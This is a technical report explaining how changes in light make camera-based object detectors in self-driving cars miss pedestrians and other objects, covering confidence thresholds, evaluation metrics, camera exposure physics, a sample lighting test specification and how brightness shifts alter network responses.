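# How changes in light make object detectors in self-driving cars miss objects, and how to assess the risk

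## How a camera-based detector finds objects, and what counts as a lighting failure

Object detection is the computer-vision task of locating every object of certain kinds in an image and identifying its kind. Automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems do this many times a second. A camera supplies images, and a neural network turns each one into a list of cars, pedestrians, cyclists and signs with their positions. Other software uses this list to plan the vehicle's path and speed. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the planning software cannot brake for that person unless radar, a laser scanner or an earlier image provides the person's position.

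Changes in light are a common cause of such gaps. Dusk, low sun, the shadow of a bridge or the exit of a tunnel change how a pedestrian looks to the camera, even if the pedestrian has not moved, and a detector can lose a person it had found a moment before. This can happen without an attack or a malfunction. Judging how serious it is requires some knowledge of how a detector produces its list of objects, because it can lose an object at several stages, and the usual benchmark scores don't reflect some of these losses.

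### From pixels to boxes

A camera converts the light that reaches its sensor into a grid of numbers called pixel values. In the common 8-bit format, these run from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A colour image holds three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how flashing emergency lights disturb driver-assistance systems, lists the system of a Tesla Model 3 at 1280 by 960 pixels and 36 frames per second. With three values per pixel, that is about 3.7 million numbers every 28 milliseconds.

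The network computes a set of candidate objects from these numbers. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines each detection as a rectangular box (given by its position, width and height), a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Detectors differ in how they locate and classify objects. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that probably contain something, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. A one-stage detector such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once") skips the proposals and predicts boxes and classes across the whole image in a single pass, which makes it fast. A transformer detector such as DETR starts with a fixed number of learned "queries" and uses information from the whole image to turn each one into either a detected object or the label "no object".

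Many detectors produce far more candidate boxes than there are objects. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes YOLO26, a recent one-stage detector with two output branches, one of which produces 8,400 candidate boxes for every image. Most of them cover background, and a real pedestrian usually gets several nearly identical boxes. The detection threshold removes every candidate whose confidence score is too low. Duplicate removal, or non-maximum suppression, then keeps the highest-scoring box in each cluster, deletes the neighbours that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this until no clusters remain. According to Jocher and colleagues, most detectors built on convolutional networks still need this second step. YOLO26's other branch, the default, does not need it because it is trained to give each object a single box, and it outputs at most 300 boxes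 per image.

A detector can miss a pedestrian in at least three ways. The network may produce no usable candidate box. It may produce a good box with a score just under the threshold. Or the box may pass the threshold but be discarded during duplicate removal because a second person stands close by with a higher score. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2019) lists this loss of nearby objects as a known weakness of duplicate removal. In each case, the planning software receives no box for that pedestrian. An engineer trying to fix the problem needs to know which failure occurred, because lowering the threshold can help only with the second.

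### The confidence score and the detection threshold

Gammelli and colleagues explain that the original YOLO calculates its confidence score by multiplying three quantities: the probability that the box contains any object, the probability of the class given that there is an object, and the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. In general, a detector's score of 0.6 does not mean there is a 60% chance that the object is real. YOLO's score can fall because the network is less certain that something is there, what it is, or where its edges are. Small drops in all three can be enough to lose a detection. With a threshold of 0.5, three factors of 0.80 give a score of 0.51, which passes, but three factors of 0.78 give 0.47, and the detector discards the object.

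Raising the threshold reduces false detections, which are reports of objects that do not exist, but makes the detector miss more real objects. False detections can make a vehicle brake or steer unnecessarily, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out for laser-based detectors. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, argue that the two errors are not equally serious. A false detection may cause an unnecessary slowdown, whereas a miss may cause a collision and, unlike a false detection, leaves no trace while the vehicle is running.

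They turn this into a rule with one setting, λ, the number of false alarms a user would accept in order to avoid one miss. Suppose a box has probability p of being a real object. Keeping it carries an expected cost of 1 − p, the chance of a false alarm. Dropping it carries an expected cost of λp. Keeping is at least as cheap when λp ≥ 1 − p, that is, when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

Someone who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss should keep any box with at least a 10% chance of being real. The threshold rises to 50% for someone who weighs the two errors equally. The rule requires a true probability, so Taylor and colleagues fit a separate model to estimate it from the detector's outputs instead of using the raw score.

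Their baseline experiment, which does use raw scores, tested a threshold chosen in good light. They used clear-day images from the driving dataset BDD100K to find a threshold at which a YOLOv8x detector, with its weights unchanged, would miss no more than 20% of the objects in an image on average. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36% with the same threshold. Lower thresholds for night scenes brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. A planner probably couldn't work with that many false objects, so lowering the threshold isn't much of a remedy on its own for this detector. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and a network trained on night driving would probably do better, but a threshold that meets its target in one kind of light may still fail to meet it in another.

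### Counting what the detector missed

To count errors, an evaluator compares the detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. The evaluator measures how well two boxes agree by their intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. This value ranges from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for a perfect match. Zou and colleagues describe a common rule that counts an object as detected if it exceeds 0.5.

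Because the cut-off is abrupt, a small shift in a predicted box can turn a found object into a missed one. For example, if a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a predicted box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover together. This overlap of 0.60 is enough for the pedestrian to count as found. If the predicted box sits another 5 pixels to the right, the overlap falls to 0.45, and the evaluator records both a missed pedestrian and a false detection, even though a vehicle would still have a box in roughly the right place. A benchmark's count of misses therefore includes some badly placed boxes as well as missed detections in the strict sense, which are real objects for which the detector reports nothing.

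Each real object can match at most one box. Any box left over is a false detection, also called a false positive, and any object left over is a missed detection, or false negative. Suppose an image contains 10 pedestrians, and at a threshold of 0.5 the detector outputs 9 boxes, of which 7 match a pedestrian. It has missed 3 people and reported 2 who do not exist. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports, is 7/10, or 0.70. Precision, the share of reported objects that are real, is 7/9, or 0.78. Other thresholds would give other figures for the same image:

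| Detection threshold | Pedestrians found, of 10 | False detections | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 7 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The average precision for a class is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted over all confidence thresholds. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes. The COCO benchmark also averages over ten overlap requirements, from 0.50 to 0.95, so that detectors with tighter-fitting boxes score higher.

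mAP is a reasonable way to rank detectors and a poor way to judge whether one is safe in changing light. A vehicle runs at one threshold, and mAP averages over all of them; Taylor and colleagues make this complaint about most research on detection in bad weather. There is also a blind spot in the arithmetic. Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size. If dusk lowered every confidence score by a fifth and left the order alone, mAP would not change at all. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, every pedestrian who used to score between 0.5 and 0.625 would disappear. For a safety judgement, recall at the threshold actually in use is the more informative figure, with the number of false detections beside it.

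Recall needs a stated unit, such as frames or whole encounters with an object. *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a solar-assisted survey robot, proposes counting both, because successive frames of one object are not independent trials. The same applies on the road, where one pedestrian may appear in seventy frames.

### Attack, fault and ordinary light

Missed detections can have very different causes, which call for different evidence. The most studied misses are those an attacker causes deliberately. An adversarial example is usually defined as an image with a change too small for a person to notice but which alters the network's output. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on automated driving, sorts attacks on object detectors into those that hide real objects, create false ones or change an object's class. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous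 Driving* (2025), one digital attack cut a detector's mAP from 29.8% to 2.59%. An attacker searches for the most damaging alteration, so this figure describes a worst case and can't be used to estimate how often similar failures occur on ordinary drives.

A fault differs from a lighting failure because a component no longer works as its maker intended. If a camera's exposure control jams and the camera delivers black frames, for example, the detector will miss everything. A diagnostic check can look for the faulty component, and a workshop can replace it.

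The third origin is ordinary light acting on a system that has no faults. For example, when the sun is low behind a pedestrian, the network may give the pedestrian a score of 0.4 even though the camera sets its exposure as designed and the network runs without error. Nobody chose the conditions, and nothing needs repair. The rest of this report uses "non-adversarial failure" in this sense. Vehicle safety standards similarly separate malfunctions, covered by ISO 26262, from systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, covered by ISO 21448.

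These cases differ in intent and in the state of the equipment, but the physics may be identical. *PaniCar* describes an unintentional and an intentional version of one threat. Flashing lights on an emergency vehicle can stop a driver-assistance system from detecting that vehicle, which is a safety problem whenever an ambulance has its lights on. An attacker who set up the same lights on purpose would produce the same image. Causes can also combine. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) includes a test of a deliberately altered stop sign in severe fog and low light, where a miss is weak evidence of what the light would have done alone. Some causes also fit more than one category. Dust on the lens, which *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) counts among the disturbances a system should withstand, could be classed as a fault or as weather.

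In safety and security work, a "threat" is a source of danger, which need not be an enemy. NIST, the United States standards institute, defines a threat to an information system as any circumstance or event with the potential to do harm, and its definition of *threat source* covers both deliberate exploitation and a situation that "may accidentally trigger a vulnerability". *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, uses "threat" for input that differs from the training data in composition but not in meaning. A street at dusk fits that description. "Adversarial" is best kept for deliberate attacks, though *Landscape of AI safety concerns* writes of "adversarial weather conditions", where "adverse" would do.

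### Poor performance in the dark and sensitivity to small changes

Light can affect a detector in two ways. The detector may find fewer objects in darkness than in daylight, or a small change in brightness may make it lose an object it had just detected. A detector can do badly on either and well on the other. It might consistently miss the same distant pedestrians all night. Or it might have excellent recall at noon but score several pedestrians so close to the threshold that a passing cloud is enough to remove them.

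Published results reflect this distinction. The night-time misses that Taylor and colleagues measured, across all the objects in real images, bear on the first question. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) comes closer to addressing the second. Pettersen and Zhu used software to brighten or darken each of 100 ordinary images in small steps on a scale from 0 to 1, and recorded the first step at which a detector's output changed. For three of their four detectors, the output changed on average at a brightening of only 0.17 to 0.25, but at a darkening of about 0.9. The fourth, a Faster R-CNN, hardly reacted to either.

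The reassuring darkening result does not show that the detector works at night, because a darkened photograph lacks the headlights, glare and sensor noise of a real night. In the experiment, "failure" meant any change in the one object that the detector recognised best, including a change of class or a shifted box, so not every failure was a missed detection. Changes in the weaker detections in the same image did not count. The brightening and darkening scales are also not necessarily comparable, since 0.2 of brightening and 0.2 of darkening may change the pixel values by different amounts.

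Averages can hide flips completely. Suppose the detector finds 7 of the 10 pedestrians in one frame and, after a slight brightness shift, 7 of the same 10 in the next. Recall is 0.70 both times, even if the detector now misses a woman stepping off the kerb, the only person the vehicle needed to brake for, and finds a man on the far pavement whom it missed before.

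## Specifying the lighting changes a detector must handle

A requirement that a detector work "in changing light" is too vague to test. One engineer might brighten some photographs by 10% and record a pass, while another might drive out of a tunnel into low sun and record a failure. An assessor needs a list of specific changes, each with a range of strengths and a way to produce it. The list should follow from the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to drive. A shuttle that runs only by day may need no entry for unlit roads, but it still needs one for the shadows of trees and buildings.

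Pixel values are easy to edit but poorly suited to specifying lighting changes. The camera alters the signal several times between the scene and the pixel, and the same change in light can produce quite different images depending on the camera's settings.

### From the scene to the pixel value

A camera's sensor is a grid of light-sensitive sites, one per pixel. During the exposure time, each site converts arriving photons into electrons. *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Mannan and Heide, 2021) models how these electrons become a pixel value. Each site can hold a limited number of electrons. An amplifier multiplies the signal, and the electronics add noise before and after amplification. A converter then rounds the result to a whole number, from 0 to 4,095 in a 12-bit sensor, and gives anything brighter the value 4,095. This is called saturation. Two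 surfaces that both exceed the maximum get the same number, however different they look to a person.

Below the maximum, and leaving out noise, Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, reduce the chain to one product:

I = E · G · φ

Here I is the pixel's intensity, E the exposure time, G the amplifier's gain and φ the rate at which photons reach the pixel. If the light halves, doubling either E or G restores the brightness, but the two images differ in noise. Photons arrive at random, so the count at a pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N. With 10,000 photons the variation is about 100, or 1% of the signal, and with 100 photons it is about 10, or 10%. A longer exposure reduces this relative variation by collecting more photons, but a higher gain does not, because it amplifies the signal and its variation together. However, according to *Optimizing Camera Exposure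 Time for Automotive Applications*, motion blur grows in direct proportion to exposure time, while the signal-to-noise ratio grows only with its square root.

Many road scenes contain more contrast than one exposure can record. Engineers express the ratio of the brightest to the darkest part of a scene in decibels, where every 20 decibels is a factor of ten. *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Bömer and colleagues, 2024) puts a typical outdoor scene at about 120 decibels, or a million to one, and a conventional sensor at 60 to 70. High-dynamic-range cameras combine a short exposure, which keeps detail in the highlights, with longer ones, which keep detail in the shadows. Each merged pixel is a weighted average of the exposures, with saturated values given zero weight. These cameras reach 120 to 140 decibels, but a scene at a tunnel entrance or exit can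 reach 180, so even they cannot record the full range there. Merging can also create artefacts around moving objects, because the exposures differ in length or start at different times.

The camera's image processor must then compress this range into the 256 levels of an ordinary 8-bit image. It uses a tone curve, which gives dark areas more levels than an even division would. With a common power curve (an exponent of 1/2.2), the darkest 1% of the sensor's range gets about 31 levels instead of 3, and the brighter half gets about 69. Rounding to whole levels erases differences smaller than one level, so a pale coat can blend into a pale wall well before either saturates. Onzon and colleagues point out that manufacturers usually tune the merging of exposures for human viewers, so it may discard detail that a detector could use. *Robust and Accurate Object Velocity Detection by Stereo Camera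 for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a stereo camera that avoids this problem by keeping a long exposure for objects and lanes separate from a short one for lights and traffic signs.

### What automatic exposure corrects, and why it lags

Automatic exposure sets the exposure time and gain of the next frame from the brightness of the current one. A simple version, which Yan and colleagues used as a baseline, multiplies the exposure by

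0.5 · M / Ī,

where M is the maximum pixel value and Ī is the average of the current image. This pulls the average towards the middle of the range. The target is a design choice: *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (2025) compares controllers that aim for 30%, 50% and 70%.

Such a controller deals well with slow changes that affect the whole scene, such as dusk or a thickening cloud. It can't fix a scene that is too bright in one place and too dark in another, and it may make it worse. Suppose half the image is white sky at 255 and half is road at 60. The average is 157.5, so the rule cuts the exposure by about a fifth and darkens a road that was already dark. The result therefore depends on which part of the image the controller measures. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) reports that, in informal experiments, giving the centre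 more weight made harmful exposure errors less likely.

At a tunnel exit, exposure correction lags behind the change in light. The camera leaves the tunnel with settings that suit the dark, so the first bright frame is overexposed before the controller can measure the new light. If the scene is ten times too bright and every pixel reads 255, the rule can only halve the exposure, because a saturated frame looks the same whether the scene is twice or ten times too bright. In this simplified case, the first three frames are completely white, the fourth is still too bright and the fifth is correctly exposed.

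Designers often slow the controller further on purpose. *Personalized Exposure Control Using Adaptive Metering and Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that a step that is too large can overshoot and make the brightness oscillate, while small steps take longer to converge. The controller of Onzon and colleagues applies only a tenth of each correction on a logarithmic scale. Even if every correction is right, an exposure that starts ten times too high is still 2.2 times too high after ten frames and takes about thirty frames to come within 10% of the target. At 36 frames per second, that takes 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 80 km/h travels roughly 18 metres.

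In the same study, Onzon and colleagues tested how a wrong starting exposure affects detection. They took 400 pairs of successive road images, simulated a wrong exposure for the first image of each pair, and let the controller correct the second before a detector processed it. With the average-brightness rule, the detector's mAP was 30.9% when the starting exposure was wrong by a factor of 1.5 and 26.8% when it was wrong by a factor of ten. Average precision for people fell from 28.9% to 23.8%. The drop at a real tunnel exit could be larger or smaller, depending on the camera, but a specification should require a separate test on frames captured before the exposure settles.

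### Offset, gain and gamma

Most laboratory tests edit finished images instead of using a camera. Three formulas cover most of these edits. In each, x is the old pixel value and x′ is the new one. The software rounds the result and limits it to the range 0 to 255.

- Offset: x′ = x + b
- Gain: x′ = g · x
- Gamma: x′ = 255 · (x / 255)^γ

An offset approximates light that spreads evenly over the sensor, such as stray light from a lamp just outside the view. A gain approximates a change in exposure or in the strength of the light on the whole scene. Gamma imitates a different tone curve. It leaves black and white unchanged and brightens the values between them if γ is below 1 or darkens them if γ is above 1.

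Multiplying pixel values by a gain matches a change in light exactly only before the tone curve is applied. With the 1/2.2 curve, halving the light multiplies the final pixel values by 0.73. An engineer who tests "half the light" by multiplying an ordinary image by 0.5 therefore simulates about 22% of the light. Engineers writing a specification should state whether its numbers refer to light or to final pixel values.

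Saturation makes the effect of small brightness changes uneven. Suppose a pedestrian in pale clothes has a pixel value of 215 and stands in front of a sunlit wall at 235, a contrast of 20 levels. Adding up to 20 to both values leaves the contrast unchanged. Beyond that, the wall stays at 255 while the pedestrian keeps getting brighter, so the contrast shrinks.

| Edit | Pedestrian | Wall | Contrast |
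| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 215 | 235 | 20 |
| Offset of +30 | 245 | 255 | 10 |
| Offset of +40 | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Gain of 1.08 | 232 | 254 | 22 |
| Gain of 1.20 | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Gamma of 0.5 | 234 | 245 | 11 |
| Gain of 0.20 | 43 | 47 | 4 |

An offset of 30 levels halves the contrast, and an offset of 40 removes it. A gain of 1.08 slightly increases the contrast, but a gain of 1.20 removes it. Later processing cannot recover the pedestrian's outline from those pixels, because both surfaces now have the value 255 and subtracting 40 gives 215 for both. A test with only a few widely spaced strengths could easily miss the point where this happens. The calculation covers only one pair of surfaces, though, and a detector may still find the person from a dark bag, a face or a shadow on the ground.

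### Shadows, low sun, flare and lamps

Offset, gain and gamma apply the same formula to every pixel, so they can shrink the contrast between two surfaces but never reverse which is brighter. A local change, such as a shadow that falls on only one of the surfaces, can reverse it. For example, suppose a pedestrian has a pixel value of 120 and the wall behind has a value of 100. If a tree's shadow falls only on the pedestrian and lowers the pedestrian's value by a sixth, both surfaces are at 100 and the contrast disappears, even though neither value is near saturation. A deeper shadow makes the pedestrian visible again, but darker than the wall. In a test image, a cast shadow is a gain that varies with position, so the assessor has to specify where its edge falls as well as how dark it is.

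When the sun is low, a pedestrian between it and the camera shows the camera an unlit side, the sky behind saturates, and automatic exposure may darken the person further. Strong light can also cause lens flare. *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Willems and colleagues, 2026) traces flare to two processes: dust and scratches scatter light in the lens, and the surfaces between glass and air reflect some of it. The stray light lands on the wrong part of the sensor and adds brightness there. Ma and colleagues ran one detector on one scene with the flare in different positions and found that the scores varied with position, regardless of the flare's intensity, so a test with flare in only one position is weak evidence. They also expect more flare from older cameras, which have gathered dust and scratches, so a result from a new, clean lens may not hold for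 the life of the vehicle.

At night, oncoming headlights cause flare and saturation, and a vehicle's own headlights may light a pedestrian's legs but leave the upper body dark. Flashing lamps change the image from frame to frame, and a still photograph captures only one moment of the cycle. Testing a detector under flashing lamps, or under LED lamps that flicker too quickly for people to notice, therefore requires video with the camera's real exposure times.

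### Why a darkened daytime image is not a night image

The easiest way to test how a detector handles darkness is to multiply a daytime image by a small gain. The result looks dark to a person, but it differs from a real night image in at least four ways.

Noise is the easiest difference to calculate. Take a surface that sends 10,000 photons to a pixel by day and 100 at night. The daytime pixel varies by 1%. Dividing the image by 100 reduces the signal and the variation together, so the edited pixel still varies by 1% (before rounding), whereas the real one varies by 10% or more. Yan and colleagues give the variance of a pixel's value as

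σ² = (G/G₀) · σₚ² · I + (G/G₀)² · σᵣ²

The first term is photon noise, which increases with the image intensity I, and the second is thermal noise. σₚ and σᵣ are constants measured for the camera at a reference gain G₀. For a given image brightness, both terms increase with gain. Automatic exposure also compensates for darkness, so a real night frame may be fairly bright on average but grainy, while the darkened daytime frame is dim and clean.

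The longer exposure causes motion blur. If a cyclist moves across the image at 300 pixels per second, an exposure of 5 milliseconds smears each edge over 1.5 pixels, and 50 milliseconds, the longest exposure that Yan and colleagues allowed, smears it over 15. They added simulated noise and blur to daytime and other road images from the Waymo driving dataset. They used a standard sensor and trained the detector together with an exposure controller. The detector's mAP was 31.6% at normal levels, 27.2% with twenty times the noise and 26.9% with four times the blur. Because the noise and blur were simulated, these figures are a rough guide to how a detector would perform on a real night.

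A darkened daytime image also has the wrong pattern of light. It keeps the shadows and evenly lit pedestrians of daylight, which comes mainly from above, whereas headlights and street lamps at night leave bright pools with darkness between them. Multiplying every pixel by the same factor also preserves the ratios of red, green and blue, while a yellowish street lamp changes them and noise hides colour in the darkest areas. An engineer can add simulated noise, blur and coloured lamps to a daytime image, but needs to check each addition against the actual camera. A darkened image is still useful for finding weaknesses with little effort.

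Real images avoid this problem but are slow to collect. For *Edge-Assisted Object Perception for Autonomous Vehicles under Challenging Exposure and Blur Conditions*, Wang, Yao and Shi recorded 10,000 images from a test car in 2024 and selected 800 with difficult exposure or blur, leaving out repeated scenes. They labelled only cars and trucks, so the set can't be used to measure how often a detector misses pedestrians.

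### A catalogue of camera failures

Assessors can start with the ready-made list of 26 named failures of a vehicle's front camera in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020). The list comes from failure modes and effects analysis, a standard engineering method for working out how each part of a device can fail, why, and with what result.

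| Part of the camera | Failures | Connection with light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lens | Wrong brightness, blur, broken lens, broken vibration reduction, dirt, flare, rain | Brightness and flare directly; dirt and scratches scatter strong light |
| Lens and camera body | Condensation, heat, sand, ice, water, salt water, wind | Mostly indirect, through droplets or crystals on the lens |
| Camera body | Electrical overload | None in particular |
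| Colour filter | Missing colour filtering | Wrong colours in any light |
| Sensor | Banding, bright lines, dead pixels, dust spots | Laser light from a lidar can damage the sensor and cause bright lines |
| Image processor | No output, or missing correction of noise, sharpness, colour fringes, lens distortion or colour reconstruction | Missing noise correction probably matters most in the dark |

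Two entries, brightness and flare, directly concern light in the image. The catalogue treats wrong brightness as a fault, caused by a broken part such as a shutter that admits too much light, but flare can also occur in a lens that works as designed. Because the catalogue lists camera failures, it has no separate entries for tunnel exits, shadows or low sun behind a pedestrian, so an assessor can't use it as a complete list of lighting changes. It also doesn't rank the failures by risk, because Ceccarelli and Secci found no reference data for credible ratings.

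They also published software that reproduces many of the failures in ordinary images. Its brightness test multiplies pixel values by ten factors: 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6, 7.5, 10 and 15. The large changes sharply reduced the scores of all six detectors they tested. The test has no factor between 1, which leaves the image unchanged, and 1.5, which already makes the pedestrian and the wall in the earlier example equally white. At a factor of 15, every value of 17 or more becomes 255. These steps are fine enough to simulate a broken shutter, but an assessor needs much finer ones around 1 to find the slight brightness change that removes a detection.

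### A sample specification

Some tests can be run on the camera without a detector. The engineering association IEEE (2025) published a standard for automotive image quality that covers flare, flicker, noise, dynamic range and contrast. According to *Automotive Camera Testing*, by the test laboratory Image Engineering, the standard's contrast measures show where a camera can and can't separate an object from its background. A better network will not restore a pedestrian's outline that the camera has lost. For tunnel exits, the useful camera measurement is settling time. In *auto exposure*, Imatest measures it from the start of the scene change until the brightness of a grey test patch has converged.

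The table below is an example for a car that drives by day and night. An assessor should replace its illustrative ranges with light measurements from the roads where the car will drive. Each test also needs a fixed detection threshold, a stated object and distance, and a note of whether automatic exposure was running. Some rows should be tested in combination, because low sun, a dusty lens and a shadow often occur together. The night row uses lux, the unit for the light that falls on a surface.

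| Change | Range to test | Where it occurs | How to produce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image brighter or darker | Pixel gain from 0.3 to 1.5, in steps of 0.02 near 1 | Passing clouds, dusk | Edit recorded images, before the tone curve if possible |
| Even veil of light | Offset from 0 to +60 levels, in steps of 5 | Strong light just outside the view | Edit recorded images |
| Different tone curve | Gamma from 0.5 to 2 | New camera software, another camera model | Reprocess raw sensor data |
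| Sudden change of light | Exposure wrong by factors of 1.5, 4 and 10, in both directions, for every frame until it settles | Tunnel entrances and exits, bridges | Drive with automatic exposure running, or replay high-dynamic-range video through a camera model |
| Cast shadow | Local gain from 0.2 to 1, with the edge beside, across and beyond the pedestrian | Trees, buildings, bridges | Screens on a test track, or simulation |
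| Low sun | Sun 0 to 15 degrees above the horizon and up to 30 degrees from the driving direction | Roads facing sunrise or sunset | Timed drives, or simulation |
| Lens flare | A grid of positions, with a clean and a dusty lens | Sun or headlights in or near the view | Move a lamp around the camera; add flare to images for a first check |
| Oncoming headlights | Dipped and full beam, 10 to 100 metres away | Unlit two-way roads | Closed road at night |
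| Night | From 20 lux to below 1 lux at the pedestrian, standing and walking | Lit streets, country roads | Night recordings with the production camera |
| Flashing lamps | All flash patterns permitted locally, over complete cycles | Emergency vehicles, roadworks | Video of real lamps |

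## Why a small brightness shift can remove a detection

Testing gain in steps of 0.02 is worthwhile only if a brightness change of a few per cent can make a detector lose an object. This can happen if the change lowers the object's score below the detection threshold, because the network computes that score by turning pixel values into features and combining them. The numbers in the worked examples are invented for illustration unless they are attributed to a named study.

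### A small drop in score at the threshold

Many detectors first compute a number that can take any value, called the logit, and then convert it to a confidence score between 0 and 1. The usual conversion is the sigmoid function, which Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes as

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the logit. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so the same fall in the logit has very different effects on a doubtful object and a clear one. A logit of 0 corresponds to a confidence of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the logit is therefore also the object's safety margin.

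| Confidence before | Logit | Confidence after the logit falls by 1 | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.97 | Found |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.87 | Found |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.60 | Found |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.46 | Missed |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.31 | Missed |

The object at 0.55 disappears, although the change inside the network was the same as for the object at 0.95. A fall of just over 0.20 units would have been enough to remove it. Every object with a confidence between 0.50 and 0.73 is within one unit of disappearing.

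Lowering the threshold shifts the range of confidence scores at risk but doesn't eliminate it. Taylor and colleagues give 0.25 as the default threshold in the Ultralytics software for YOLO. At that threshold, the object whose confidence fell from 0.55 to 0.31 is still detected, but a fall of 1 in the logit would remove objects that start between 0.25 and 0.48.

The experiment by Taylor and colleagues gives some idea of how many real misses come from the threshold. When they kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.001, their YOLOv8x detector produced about 150 boxes per training image. Even then, it never found 11 to 18% of the objects, and no threshold could recover those. Lowering the threshold reduced night-time misses from 28–36% to 20%, so at least 8 to 16 percentage points were objects that had a usable box with too low a score. The experiment compared day with night and did not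 measure how many objects a slight change in brightness would make the detector miss.

### How brightness changes a filter's response

The logit depends on features, which the network computes with filters. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies to each region of the image in turn. It multiplies each pixel value xᵢ in the region by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and adds a constant c, the bias. The network then applies an activation function to the result. Albarghouthi describes a very popular one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

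If a gain g and an offset b change every pixel, the response before the activation function becomes

r′ = g · Σwᵢxᵢ + b · Σwᵢ + c.

A change in brightness multiplies the filter's weighted sum by the gain, adds the offset times the sum of the weights, and leaves the bias unchanged. Because the bias doesn't shrink with the image, modest dimming can have a large effect. Suppose the weighted sum is 2.0 and the bias is −1.6, so the feature's value is 0.4. Dimming the image by 10% gives 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, half the original value. Dimming it by 20% gives 1.6 − 1.6 = 0, and the feature disappears. Brightening the original image by 20% gives 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8, double the original value.

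These percentages refer to final pixel values. With the common 1/2.2 tone curve, a 20% drop in pixel values corresponds to about 39% less light, which a passing cloud can easily cause before automatic exposure adjusts. Many recent detectors use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so their features weaken gradually instead of dropping to zero, but the bias has the same effect on them.

*Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) shows that an image classifier without biases gives the same prediction when every pixel is multiplied by the same positive number. All the class scores grow or shrink by the same factor, so the highest stays the highest. This guarantee does not fully carry over to a detector, which compares a score with a fixed threshold. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the logit must be at least −1.10. In a detector without biases, an object with a logit of −1.00 (confidence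 0.27) passes, but multiplying every pixel by 1.2 takes the logit to −1.20 (confidence 0.23), and the detector misses the object.

Offsets are easier to cancel. If a filter's weights add up to zero, the term b · Σwᵢ vanishes. For example, an edge filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour gives 20 for pixels of 100 and 120, and still gives 20 after an offset of 30, provided neither pixel saturates. It does not cancel gain, since dimming both pixels by 20% reduces the difference to 16. *Offset equivariant networks and their applications* (2022) instead uses weights that sum to 1 to build networks whose output rises by exactly as much as the input. Ordinary training imposes neither condition, so the filters in a typical detector let part of an offset through.

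A zero-sum filter can also cancel gain if it works on the logarithms of the pixel values, because the logarithm turns multiplication into addition. *You Only Look Around* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this principle in a detector module. It models a pixel value as the product of terms for the angle between surface and light, the strength of the light in that colour, and the reflectance of the object. After taking logarithms, subtracting neighbouring pixels of the same colour removes the effect of the light's strength, if the light is nearly equal at both. Subtracting one colour from another at the same pixel removes the effect of the angle, so the result of both subtractions depends only on the object's reflectance.

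Hong and colleagues' results suggest that exact cancellation explains only a small part of the improvement. On ExDark, a set of photographs taken in poor light, the mAP of a detector called TOOD (counting boxes with an overlap of at least 0.5) rose from 72.5% to 74.7% with the extra learned filters, and to 75.2% when the filter weights also had to sum to zero. The zero-sum rule therefore accounted for 0.5 points of the 2.7-point gain. Hong and colleagues also trained and tested TOOD on ordinary COCO images and on artificially brightened ones. On the brightened set, mAP was 1.2 points lower for the plain detector and 1.1 points lower for the modified one, so the modification hardly reduced the loss. Because both detectors had trained on brightened images, this comparison does not show how either would perform in unfamiliar light.

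### What normalisation layers cancel

Most convolutional detectors contain normalisation layers, commonly batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a measure of spread. During training, the layer calculates both from the current batch of images. In a vehicle, it normally uses fixed averages stored during training, so it subtracts and divides by the same numbers at noon and at dusk and doesn't correct for the change in brightness.

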